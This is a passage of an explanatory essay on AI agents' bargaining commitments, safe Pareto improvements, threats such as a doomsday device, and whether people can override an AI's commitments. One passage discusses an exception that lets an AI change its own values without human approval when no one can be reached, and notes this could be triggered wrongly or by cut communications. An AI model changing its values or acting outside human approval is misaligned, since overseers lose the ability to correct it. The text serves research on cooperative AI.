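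The players can sometimes avoid the crash by involving someone outside the game. Suppose the second player can't concede, so the highest total payoff is 6. The players sell an investor a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, then instead of crashing they choose real actions worth 6 in total and pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9. An investor who expects each player to dare one sixth of the time would pay up to 2/3 for the contract, and the players share this money whatever happens. This works only if the investor can't influence the players and they haven't bound themselves to a choice before the sale.

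Sauerberg and Oesterheld checked how often such improvements exist by generating 50,000 two-player games with random payoffs for each size from three to nine actions per player. Instructions like those in the desert example could improve 6% of the games. Token games could improve 9% without payments and 46% with them, but about 71% of the improvements with payments could make only one player better off. The calculation doesn't test whether people or AI agents would agree to an improvement, or would play the token game as the theory assumes.

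### Why agents might not adopt them

An agent may worry that its rival will become more aggressive if a clash would do less damage. Suppose, in the dispute over the successor's values, A would normally accept 20% to avoid the doomsday device, but a fight without the device would give each side 30% on average. If B agrees to renegotiate, A does better by refusing B's demand. B then gets 30% on average instead of 80%, so it has good reason not to renegotiate.

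The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that B should agree only if A's demands don't depend on whether B takes part, a condition it calls participation independence. This may not be enough, because A might demand 60% whether or not B takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that B would refuse. The Center hasn't settled whether agents also need to rule out this second kind of influence.

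The proofs by DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents choose their programs independently and don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without the first assumption, but the Center hasn't confirmed this. The Center also reports that one of the published algorithms needs repair because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves a rival with little to lose by bargaining harder.

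Agents must also choose the same improvement. If one AI proposes a fight without the doomsday device and the other proposes a coin toss, their programs return to the original demands and B triggers the device. DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee partly solves this problem, but players may still disagree about how to divide any further gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because players can then shift gains from one to the other.

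An early decision can rule out all these designs. An agent might bind itself to an unconditional threat before it has heard of renegotiation. It might also make other commitments before adopting a surrogate goal, and a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it first. The Center plans to test whether language models endorse such commitments. So far, it has reported only anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

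### Letting people override the commitment

A simpler remedy is to let a person cancel an AI agent's commitment. In Chicken, this works like an exit without a fee, so B will insist if it is sure that A's owner would cancel. But the commitment can stay credible if B thinks the owner may not cancel. As with the exit fee, B should yield unless it thinks A is more than 79% likely to back out.

An owner could therefore keep much of the commitment's force by limiting when people can intervene. One option is a review before the commitment becomes final, which would catch mistakes that people can recognise early. Another is to let an independent reviewer cancel the commitment because of a malfunction or false information, but not just because the rival has resisted. However, a rival may be able to fake a malfunction, and a real emergency may leave the reviewer too little time. The shortage of time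 is most severe with an automatic system that retaliates within minutes.

An override can also weaken commitments that benefit everyone. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each AI commits to being friendly if the other is. If A's owner can override this commitment after B has acted, A can be aggressive and get 50 instead of 30, leaving B with nothing. B therefore won't trust the commitment, and both will get 20.

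A penalty paid to the partner would help here. If A had to pay B 30 for breaking the agreement, A would end up with 20 and B would be fully compensated. The owner would then have no reason to cheat, but could still pay to leave if an emergency made staying in the agreement worse for A than the penalty. Another possibility is to let people cancel an agent's threats but not its promises. This would protect cooperation but weaken threats that prevent attacks.

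Developers could instead limit which commitments an agent may make. For example, they might ban unconditional threats of severe harm but allow contracts with exit penalties. Such a ban would constrain only agents that follow it, and rivals could exploit an agent they know can't threaten them. Broad restrictions might also block useful commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that efforts to stop agents from committing too early could delay the commitments needed for safe Pareto improvements.

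Requiring human approval can cause a similar problem. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot contact a human. But an AI with that exception could change its values whenever it wrongly concluded that nobody was available, or if someone deliberately cut its communications.

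The language model experiments in the earlier sections didn't test human override. The closest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues' simulated bank, which survived more often when depositors could leave their commitments with notice than when they couldn't leave early. Commitments can therefore still be useful when they include a right to leave, although the two sets of rules also differed in other ways.
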